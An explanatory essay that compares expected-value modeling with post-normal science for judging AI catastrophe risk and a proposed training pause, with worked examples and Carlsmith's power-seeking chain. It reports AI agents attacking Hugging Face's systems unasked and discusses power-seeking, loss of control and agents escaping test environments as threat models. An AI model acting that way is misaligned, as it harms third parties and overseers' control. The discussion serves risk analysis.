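# Post-Normal Science and Expected-Value Modeling as Ways to Judge AI Catastrophe

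## Two approaches to a catastrophe that has never happened

A government adviser who must say whether companies should stop training frontier (the most capable) AI models for one year can use either of two established approaches. In expected-value modeling, analysts ask experts how probable a catastrophe is with and without the pause, and multiply each probability by what people stand to lose. Post-normal science is an approach to policy problems where facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. It brings in people other than experts to help judge the evidence. Both approaches are older than today's AI and were developed for other dangers.

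In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers, companies and forecasters all considered a pause in AI development. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, members of the US Congress introduced companion bills in the House and Senate in September that would halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The House version generally covers systems that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Neither bill has become law. Meanwhile, some developers have paused work voluntarily. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its rival Anthropic delayed pretraining, the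 long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

Informed people disagree about whether to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A day later, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

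The adviser cannot settle the matter by counting past AI catastrophes, because there have been none, only incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) granted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That forecast depends on a judgement about how fast capabilities will grow and how well safeguards will hold, so an adviser who relies on the forecast also relies on that judgement.

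### Expected value and subjective probability

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller can buy a train ticket for one fixed departure, or pay €30 more for one valid all day. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her meeting will overrun. If it does and she has the fixed ticket, she would have to buy a new one for €100.

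Fixed ticket: 0.2 × €100 + 0.8 × €0 = an expected loss of €20  
Flexible ticket: a certain loss of €30

On these numbers she should take the fixed ticket. If she put the chance of an overrun at 0.4, the expected loss would be €40 and the flexible ticket would be the better buy. The two options break even at 0.3.

Her 0.2 is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, whether or not there are frequencies to base it on. The traveller could improve her estimate by checking how many of her past meetings ran late. An AI catastrophe has no past cases to check, so the number has to come from models, analogies and judgement, and two careful experts may give very different ones. Much of the method's appeal is that the arithmetic works the same way in both cases. Analysts can keep reasoning without data, and when two of them disagree, they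 can find out whether they differ about the probability or the value of the outcome.

The €100 can be the harder number to set, though it is easy here because railways publish their prices. If the late train meant missing a funeral, no price list would give the value of arriving on time, and two travellers with the same beliefs about the meeting could reasonably buy different tickets.

Amodei objects to people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. This is a good objection to asking for a single probability of doom, but it applies much less to expected-value modeling, where the analyst has to estimate a separate probability for each option. The traveller's choice of ticket doesn't affect whether her meeting overruns, but a pause might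 change the chance of catastrophe. It might lower the chance by giving safety researchers time, or raise it by letting less careful developers catch up. A model that used the same probability with and without a pause would leave out the reason for considering one.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists count people who may live centuries from now among those with something to lose, so they give special attention to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An analyst can calculate expected values without accepting longtermism, for example by counting only the deaths and damage of the next ten years. A person can also care a great deal about the distant future without calculating expected values. The two ideas often appear together because even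 a small probability of extinction can outweigh almost everything else once the calculation includes future generations.

Expected value goes back to the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game of chance. Governments took up the related practice of cost-benefit analysis much later. In the United States, the Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs. Nuclear analysts then had to consider accidents worse than any that American plants had suffered. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the likelihood of such accidents by breaking each one into a sequence of failures and multiplying the probabilities along the sequence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper, and the researchers who followed him applied the same kind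 of reasoning to human extinction.

### Post-normal science

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz had risk studies like these in mind when they proposed post-normal science. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) wrote that computer models had become the usual way of producing statements about the future, yet the numbers that went into them "may simply be guesses collected from experts". Often the only check on a model's output was another model that nobody could test either. They worried less about the guessing, which may be unavoidable, than about how little effort analysts made to find out how good the guesses were.

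The four conditions that define a post-normal problem come from this paper, and so does the name. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used "normal science" for the routine puzzle-solving by which a field advances between upheavals, while researchers share basic assumptions and seldom argue about them. Funtowicz and Ravetz focused on how this routine lets scientists handle uncertainty more or less automatically, with standard techniques, and leave values unmentioned. They used "post-normal" for situations in which the routine no longer works.

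Their main example was the rise in sea level. Human activity changes the biosphere, which changes the climate, which raises the sea, and every link in the chain is highly uncertain. Yet rebuilding coastal cities and resettling people takes so long that governments must begin before the evidence is complete. Waiting for all the facts, they wrote, "would be another form of imprudence". In a smaller case, lead in petrol, people came to agree that the danger to public health was unacceptable although conclusive environmental or epidemiological evidence was still lacking. Post-normal science came from disputes like these over pollution and hazardous technology. It also owes something to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1972 gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

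In ordinary research, a few specialists check a paper for faults before publication. For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed an extended peer community, in which everyone with a stake in an issue, expert or not, helps judge the quality of the evidence used to decide it. They examine the finished result, the process behind it, the people who carried it out and the purposes it serves. Lyme disease shows why this might help. Local residents were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of what turned out to be an unknown illness carried by ticks.

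Critics have often taken the name to mean that a new kind of science should displace the old. But the 1993 paper calls post-normal science "not a replacement for traditional forms of science" and does not challenge scientists' technical competence in their own fields. Funtowicz wrote in a later guide that normal science is still necessary but no longer sufficient. He and Ravetz argued that science deals better with such problems when more people check it. Their argument did not rest on a general wish for more democracy, so it would fail if wider scrutiny did not improve the evidence, even if there were other reasons to consult the public.

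The Lyme residents knew something that the doctors did not, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The argument from local knowledge is therefore weaker for AI than for a polluted river, though it still has some force. Employees of AI companies see things that outside scientists cannot, and 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nurses and bank staff know what happens when their networks go down. People with no special knowledge of AI can also see when an expected-value model has left out a harm or benefit they care about.

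Post-normal science has a practical drawback for an adviser with a deadline. An extended peer community may end in a well-documented disagreement, whereas an expected-value calculation ranks the options even when its inputs are shaky. When a reader asked Funtowicz what he meant by the "resolution" of policy issues, he answered that he meant a process, and that some issues might have no solution.

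### Three questions in one

The debate over whether to pause AI development often merges the questions of who estimates the risk, who decides what matters, and who has the right to decide. Amodei's case against a pause touches on all three. He argues that a pause is infeasible, which is a question of fact, and undesirable, which depends on how he weighs the benefits of AI against its dangers and against the prospect of authoritarian states building it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, which leaves the decision with the company.

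Estimating the risk takes both knowledge and some distance from the outcome. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks it would take many years. For an adviser weighing a one-year pause, this disagreement matters more than almost any other, and no measurement can settle it today. The claim that a pause is infeasible is just as open to challenge. Members of an interdisciplinary research group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments could sustain a global training pause for a decade or more by controlling the supply of chips, since a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing them. An estimate isn't wrong just because the person making it has an interest in the answer, but Funtowicz and Ravetz observed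 that when an expert works for an interested party, the employer's interests define the expert's role, and uncertainties look smaller from within that role. That is a reason to have other people check the estimates, whichever conclusion they support.

Deciding what matters is a different kind of task, and skill in machine learning does not qualify anyone for it. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Experts can help estimate whether a model crosses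 that line, but no experiment could show that the threshold should be 50 people rather than 500, or that mass unemployment should be left off the list. The word "imminent" also excludes the slower dangers that worry longtermists most. An expected-value model needs such judgements before it can produce any answer, and the formula does not determine who should make them.

Knowing a risk well does not give someone the authority to accept it for others. A surgeon usually knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, and may have a sound idea of what the patient would want, but the patient still has to consent. Both leading companies accept something like this in principle. OpenAI calls the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", and Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology.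 They leave open who speaks for society. The bills in Congress would give the power to a new department. Anthropic's draft would have a federal judge order the suspension of a model at the request of the Commerce Department, and would forbid every other federal agency to suspend one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her coauthor Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and deliberate. They object that the companies engage the outside evaluators they have promised to admit and also define the risk thresholds.

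Neither approach can confer this authority. Even the most accurate expected-value model would give its makers no right to impose the result, and Funtowicz and Ravetz asked their extended peer community to judge evidence, not to vote on what to do. For now the power lies largely with the developers. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported. Washington did force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, but OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI has complained that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

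## Sorting the questions by kind of uncertainty

Whether to pause frontier training for a year depends on many smaller questions, which are uncertain in different ways. How often does a model complete a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which attackers practise? Does a model give real help to someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon? How likely are people to lose control of an advanced AI system? How much risk of human extinction is acceptable? Evaluators can answer the first question by running the test many times and counting the successes, but counting would not help with the last. Scholars of science policy have proposed several ways to sort such questions, and the adviser needs one before choosing a method.

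### The diagram of 1993

In the paper that gave post-normal science its name, Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis shows systems uncertainties, meaning how far people are from understanding or managing a complex system as a whole. The vertical axis shows decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments the parties have in the issue. Two arcs around the origin divide the diagram into three zones.

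Applied science lies nearest the corner where uncertainty and stakes are both low. The uncertainty here is technical inexactness, which researchers manage with standard routines such as calibrating instruments and calculating confidence intervals. A hospital laboratory that measures the potassium in a blood sample works in this zone.

Professional consultancy comes next. Its uncertainty is methodological, meaning that the practitioner doubts whether a theory or a piece of information is reliable enough for the case at hand. A doctor interpreting the potassium result alongside a patient's odd symptoms must use judgement, and two good doctors may judge differently, so patients can ask for a second opinion without insulting anyone. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought it just as unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard model for a complex plant.

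The outer zone is post-normal science. The uncertainty here is epistemological, meaning that it lies at the core of the problem and is close to ignorance, as when modellers cannot tell whether they have left out something that would overturn the result. A problem also belongs here if the parties' purposes conflict. Either high uncertainty or high stakes is enough.

Each zone contains the smaller ones. During an epidemic of an unknown disease, laboratories still measure potassium the same way, but a wider group helps decide which measurements are worth making and whether the results are good enough to act on. Users check the products of applied science, clients help assess a consultant's work, and everyone with a stake helps assess work on post-normal problems. Whoever places a question on the diagram therefore also decides who may check the answer.

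### Trans-science

Weinberg's (1972) older idea of trans-science covers some of the same ground. His first example in *Science and trans-science* was radiation. If its effect is proportional to the dose, then about 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit regulators had set, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Nuclear accidents raised a similar difficulty. Engineers put the chance of a catastrophe at something like one in ten million per reactor per year, so they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect even one. They had calculated this figure from the failure rates of tested components, and they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

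Weinberg used the word "trans-science" for three kinds of question. Some would cost too much to settle. Some concern a subject too variable for exact prediction, such as what a particular leader will do in a crisis. Others are about what is valuable, which no experiment can settle. A letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. That distinction matters for a pause in AI development, because an extra year can help only with questions that more research might settle.

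Funtowicz and Ravetz distinguished post-normal science from trans-science. They read Weinberg as describing problems that differ from applied science only in scale or technical feasibility, which would place those problems at about the level of professional consultancy. This reading fits his examples of the mice and the reactors but leaves out the questions of value he also included. A deeper difference is when outsiders get involved. Weinberg wanted scientists to answer everything science can answer first, with the rest going to politics or to formal hearings in which opposing sides argue before a board. Funtowicz and Ravetz held that facts and values cannot realistically be separated in post-normal problems, so outsiders should help check the science too.

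Some of Weinberg's evidence supports wider scrutiny. He compared American nuclear reactors with Soviet pressurised water reactors, which until shortly before he wrote had no containment shells to hold in radioactive material after an accident. American citizens, unlike Soviet citizens, could take part in the debate over reactor safety. Weinberg considered the stronger American emphasis on safety an advantage, and credited public participation to the extent that it had caused that emphasis. He could not show how much it had contributed, because an influential expert committee also oversaw American reactors.

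### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, sorts states of knowledge without considering the stakes. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he distinguishes four conditions by how confident people are about what might happen and, separately, how confident they are about the probabilities.

Under risk, people are confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so analysts can multiply magnitudes by probabilities. Airline safety statistics come close to this. Under uncertainty, in the strict sense that goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, people can say what might happen but have no firm basis for probabilities. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what counts as harm or which harm matters most. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, some people worried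 about human health and others about who would control the seed, so they could have gone on disagreeing even after seeing exactly what the crops did. Under ignorance, people cannot even list all the possibilities. Formal risk assessments at first missed the damage that seemingly harmless industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer, and the early warnings came from dissenters outside those assessments.

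A question can look like a matter of risk within each study, while a comparison of the studies reveals deeper uncertainty. In an earlier *Nature* article, Stirling summarised 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking. Energy analysts had decades of operating experience to draw on, which analysts of AI catastrophe lack, so a single confident estimate of AI risk deserves at least as much suspicion.

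### Four questions about AI

The table sorts the adviser's four questions by uncertainty alone. The stakes are high for all of them if they feed into a decision about a pause.

| Question | Level of uncertainty | Zone | Stirling's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a model complete a cyber range? | Technical | Applied science | Risk |
| Does a model give real help towards a weapon? | Methodological | Professional consultancy | Mostly uncertainty |
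| How likely is loss of control? | Epistemological | Post-normal science | Uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance |
| How much extinction risk is acceptable? | Ethical | Post-normal science | Ambiguity |

Suppose a model completes a cyber range in 12 runs out of 40. Its success rate is 30%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. More runs would narrow the interval, and people who disagree about AI policy can still agree on the count. But the 30% measures only one model, with one set of tools, on one simulated network. A company under real attack has staff who notice and respond, so an analyst who asks what the 30% means for that company is already doing more than applied science.

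Evaluators cannot let volunteers build a weapon to see whether an AI model helps, but they can set harmless tasks that need similar skills and compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who don't. Specialists then have to judge how much the results matter, since a real attacker would also need materials, money and patience. Two competent specialists may disagree, so the adviser should ask both for their reasons before averaging their answers.

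Loss of control resembles Weinberg's reactor accident in that analysts can break it into steps but cannot show that they have listed every path. It is harder to assess, because reactor engineers had failure statistics for many of their components, and AI analysts have little that is comparable. Its probability is also not obviously tiny. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged every one of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, though these figures are expert opinion and cannot replace the missing statistics. Experts may also mean different things by "loss of control", such as human extinction, a swarm of agents that nobody can remove from the internet, or a slow slide into dependence on machines. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI.

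Better measurement would not settle what risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed that a year of training carried a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction and that a pause would halve it, people could still reasonably disagree about whether to pause. Much would depend on how the question was framed. Stirling points out that regulators may ask what is safest, whether something is tolerable, or whether it is worse than what people already have, and that each question can lead to a different answer. The one-in-10,000 figure favours a pause if the government asks what is safest, but it might favour going ahead if the government asks whether the risk is worse than those it already accepts from other sources.

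### Can a probability express every kind of uncertainty?

Expected-value modelers have an objection to all this sorting. Bayesians, who reason with subjective probabilities, hold that a person can give one for any event, and a choice between two bets can bring the number out. Offer an expert a prize either if people lose control of an AI system by 2040, or if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 turns out to be red. With one red ball in the urn, the expert may prefer to bet on loss of control, and with fifty red balls, on the urn. If the two bets are equally attractive at eight red balls, the expert's probability is 0.08. (The method assumes that the winner could still enjoy the prize, which is an awkward assumption about a catastrophe.)

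The Bayesian can add that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them, and that a stated probability is at least open to criticism. The traveller who pays €30 extra for a flexible ticket acts as if the chance of a late meeting were above 0.3. A government that goes ahead without a pause acts as if the expected harm a pause would avert were smaller than the losses it would cause, even if no official wrote down a number.

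Stirling quotes the claim that "it is always possible to obtain a probability" and partly accepts it, because people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty. But he objects that different people will assign different ones, and that no calculation can turn them into a single objective value. Many Bayesians would agree, since they don't claim their probabilities are objective. The objection does apply to an adviser who gives a minister one figure as though someone had measured it.

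Ambiguity raises a different difficulty, because a probability has to be the probability of something. An analyst can define three kinds of loss of control and collect a number for each, which is better than collecting one number for a vague phrase. Someone must still decide how bad each one would be, and whether to leave any of them out. Stirling also appeals to Nobel-winning work on rational choice, which shows that no general method can guarantee a unique best answer when people rank the options differently. The difficulty appears with only three committee members:

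- The first prefers a pause to licensing, and licensing to no limits.
- The second prefers licensing to no limits, and no limits to a pause.
- The third prefers no limits to a pause, and a pause to licensing.

A majority then prefers a pause to licensing, another prefers licensing to no limits, and a third prefers no limits to a pause. Whichever option the committee picks, two of its members would prefer the same alternative. Still, Stirling goes too far when he concludes that definitive science-based decisions are a contradiction in terms. The results rule out a method that always works, but in many real disputes the majority rankings do not form a cycle.

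Ignorance is even harder for a Bayesian to handle. An analyst can add a line for "something nobody has thought of" and give it a probability of, say, 0.02. But an expected-value calculation also requires estimates of how bad the unknown event would be and whether a pause would make it more or less likely, and there is no evidence for either number. This gap already affects the assessment of AI. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), a study of how AI developers handle risk in their work, found that the usual frameworks, such as impact assessments and standards, cover established risks but miss those that come from novelty and lack of knowledge. For conditions like these, Stirling suggests asking how reversible a choice is if it later proves to be a mistake. That favours a pause in one respect, since companies can resume training after a year, but a country that loses its lead to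 a rival during that year may not get it back.

Imprecise probabilities offer a middle position. Instead of one number, the analyst gives a range, which is narrow where the evidence is good and wide where it is thin. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) separates situations in which precise probabilities are well founded from those of deep uncertainty. If the traveller's chance of a late meeting lies between 0.1 and 0.25, the fixed ticket is the better buy across the whole range, and a more exact figure is unnecessary. If it lies between 0.2 and 0.35, the fixed ticket has an expected loss of between €20 and €35, against a certain €30 for the flexible one, so the range alone does not settle the choice.

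The traveller then needs a rule for choosing. Someone who wants to limit the worst expected loss buys the flexible ticket, because €30 is less than €35. Someone who wants the smallest possible regret buys the fixed ticket, because it can be at most €5 worse than the alternative, while the flexible ticket can be €10 worse. The facts give no reason to prefer either rule. The same problem is harder for a pause, because experts may disagree even about whether it would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe.

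Bayesians have good arguments against ranges as well. An analyst who cannot defend 0.2 as a probability may find it no easier to defend 0.2 as the lower end of a range. Judging each option by its worst expected result can also lead someone to refuse a certain gain. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. One bet pays €15 if it stays dry and costs €10 if it rains, and another pays €15 if it rains and costs €10 if it stays dry. The worst expected result of each bet is a loss of €7.50, so she refuses both, although taking both would earn her €5 whatever the weather. An adviser who applies this worst-case rule to one policy at a time can make the same mistake, and should compare whole packages of policies.

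Governments can act without precise probabilities. Smith and Stern (2011) argued that the lack of usable probabilities from climate science rules out an expected-utility analysis, which measures outcomes by how much people value them instead of in money, but that policymakers can still manage the risks rationally. They can ask whether what is known now strongly favors acting immediately. The adviser can ask the same question about a pause, and a probability range for each option would help answer it.

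### Testing the diagram on AI

Few publications apply post-normal science to AI directly. *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Project Syndicate, 2018) called AI "a perfect example" of a post-normal puzzle, but it was a commentary for policymakers about predictive algorithms, and AI has changed a lot since. Kovacic and Biggeri (2023), in *Post-normal science 30 years on*, listed many fields the idea had influenced, including ecological economics, epidemiology and toxicology, but not AI. The founders of post-normal science and their colleagues have mostly stayed with health and the environment. De Marchi and Funtowicz (2026), in *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science*, identify the policy questions that suit the approach, using a case from environmental health, and Funtowicz (2025), in *High stakes, low certainty*, spoke about public health emergencies.

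In related work on AI, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns values that Kuhn thought scientists share, such as accuracy and simplicity, into rules that people can audit, and adds a margin of safety for the worst case. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter and three coauthors, aims to combine qualitative and quantitative understanding of frontier AI risk. Neither paper tests the 1993 diagram.

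In an article that Kovacic and Biggeri summarise, Haklay and colleagues used the diagram's three zones to classify citizen science projects, in which members of the public take part in research. They found projects in every zone, most of them in applied science and professional consultancy. They also criticised the idea of an extended peer community as too generic because it does not distinguish between the many ways people can contribute.

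Nobody in particular has the job of placing a question on the diagram, and AI makes this weakness more serious. Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote only that it is possible in principle to identify the dominant uncertainties and stakes. A developer would gain from treating loss of control as an engineering problem for its own staff, and a campaigner would gain from calling even a routine test post-normal. Stirling accepts that people will always judge the state of knowledge subjectively. Scientists can also misjudge the limits of their own field. Weinberg recalled a bitter dispute over low-level radiation in which neither side was quite willing to say that science could not settle the matter. The adviser could ask people with opposing interests to place each question separately and give their reasons. If they agree that a question is technical, specialists can deal with it. Disagreement is a reason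 to let more people check the answer.

The rule that high stakes are enough to make a question post-normal also causes trouble. If a test result could halt training worth billions of dollars, a literal reading makes every question behind the pause post-normal, even the accuracy of the clock that times the runs. The scheme then no longer separates the questions. The nested zones partly solve this, because routine work stays routine within a larger dispute. The adviser can go further and use the stakes to place the decision as a whole, and the uncertainty to place each question that feeds into it. This departs from the 1993 rule, but it keeps specialists in charge of the counting without also letting them decide whether to pause.

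Stakes can still matter for routine questions. Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that when a company owns a result that bears on public policy, a dispute over confidentiality can turn simple applied science into a struggle over citizens' right to know. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so an outsider who accepts that counting successes on a cyber range is simple may still reasonably want to see the records.

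Finally, questions can change zones. Funtowicz and Ravetz meant the diagram to be dynamic, with debate prompting research and research narrowing the debate. They called substances such as dioxin "yo-yo risks" because expert opinion of their danger rises and falls, and they thought policy on these should rest on the uncertainty itself. Engineers can also move a question by changing the technology. Weinberg described how new reactors emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original rules allowed. This brought the disputed dose much closer to zero, the dose all scientists could agree was harmless.

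Questions about AI move both toward applied science and away from it. Repeated trials could bring the weapon question closer, and analysts can use records of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face to count how often agents exceed their instructions, which is one part of the loss-of-control question. But these findings describe particular models, so when a developer trains a more capable one, specialists have to judge again how far the old results apply. A pause in training would give evaluators time to finish testing existing models.

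## Modeling the paths to an AI catastrophe

The likelihood of losing control of an advanced AI system is the hardest of the adviser's four questions to put a number on, because nobody can count past cases or run a harmless trial. Analysts usually build a risk model, which lists the steps leading to a harm and assigns a probability to each. They hope several narrow questions will be easier to judge than one broad one.

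Suppose a clinic manager wants the probability that a power cut will spoil the vaccines in her fridge before the end of the year. Her question is definite enough to answer because it names an outcome and a date. She then lists the steps that must all happen: the mains fail for longer than the fridge can stay cold, the backup generator also fails, and the staff are too slow to move the vaccines. She estimates their probabilities at 20%, 10% and 50%.

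0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, a chance of 1%

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The 10% is the chance that the generator fails when the mains has failed. That may be higher than its failure rate in monthly tests, since the storm that brings down the power lines may also flood the basement where the generator stands. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole sequence, so any error comes from the numbers or from the list of steps.

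### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this procedure to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power over people in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a date he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. The probability he gave each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

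| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect the world | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
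| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that strong incentives would be missing, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work instead. On the third step, he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thought developers might get a long way by training against misbehaviour they could observe. On the fourth, he expected early, smaller failures to alert people, and weighed this against competition between companies and the likelihood that some would be careless. He put the fifth at only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very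 far from the end of human control.

He rounded the product to 5% and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that did not fit the six steps. He called the estimate highly unstable because plausible changes to the inputs moved it a great deal. He also warned that most of the people he discussed these questions with already worried about them. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even certainty about the first step, that such systems will arrive by 2070, would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he must have become more worried about a later step or about paths outside the six steps.

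Forecasts relevant to the first step have moved since then. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and projections from computing power now centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. This milestone is somewhat different from Carlsmith's, but if an analyst raised the first step to 95% and changed nothing else, the overall estimate would be 7.5%.

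Carlsmith did not consider what policies might reduce the risk, but the chain helps the adviser see which steps a pause could affect. Stopping training for one year would barely change what is possible by 2070, but it might make the third step less likely if safety researchers used the time well. If it lowered that step from 40% to 36%, the final figure would fall from 5.1% to 4.6%. If the pause also let less careful developers catch up, and this raised the fourth step from 65% to 70%, the final figure would be 5.0% and most of the benefit would be gone. These changes are invented, but the calculation shows that the adviser needs experts to judge how much a pause would change each of these two steps.

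### Trees and networks

Carlsmith's chain follows a single path. Engineers who have to keep track of many paths draw them as trees or networks.

An event tree starts from one event and branches forward. In the clinic, it would start with the power cut. The generator either starts or fails, and if it fails, the staff either move the vaccines in time or do not. Each branch ends in an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch. For AI, the starting event might be an agent breaking out of its test environment, and the branches would depend on whether its developer noticed and whether the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

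A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The manager asks what could spoil the vaccines at all, and finds that a broken thermostat could do it without any power cut. A fault tree joins causes with "and" when all of them are necessary and with "or" when any one is enough. If a broken thermostat has a 0.5% chance of spoiling the vaccines, and the two paths are independent, the total is

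0.01 + 0.005 − (0.01 × 0.005) = 0.01495, or about 1.5%

The subtraction avoids counting twice the unlucky year in which both happen.

A Bayesian network represents each uncertain quantity as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Each point has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the points whose arrows lead into it. The manager could add a point for a severe storm, with one arrow to the mains and another to the generator. When forecasters predict a storm, she sets that point to "yes", and both failure probabilities rise. This makes networks useful when one cause has several effects.

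Nuclear engineers learned that such models are useful but that trusting their totals is dangerous. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used event trees to follow what could happen after a failure such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail when needed. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and compared the danger to the public with that of falling meteorites.

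In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. One accident could not show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right. But Rasmussen's team had already identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so their account of the paths to an accident held up better than their claims about how certain the probabilities were.

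### A model of AI in cyberattacks

Most AI risk models with documented inputs are recent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. One of the most detailed attempts concerns cybercrime, where at least some records exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

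For each kind of attack, they estimated the number of attackers, how many times a year each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year in dollars. To estimate the probability of success, they broke each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

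They first used historical data and expert review to model a world in which attackers got no real help from AI. Then they asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given test problem. The problems came from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. In the resulting Bayesian network, arrows run from the benchmark results to the quantities that AI might change. An analyst can enter results for a stronger system, real or hypothetical, and see how the expected damage changes.

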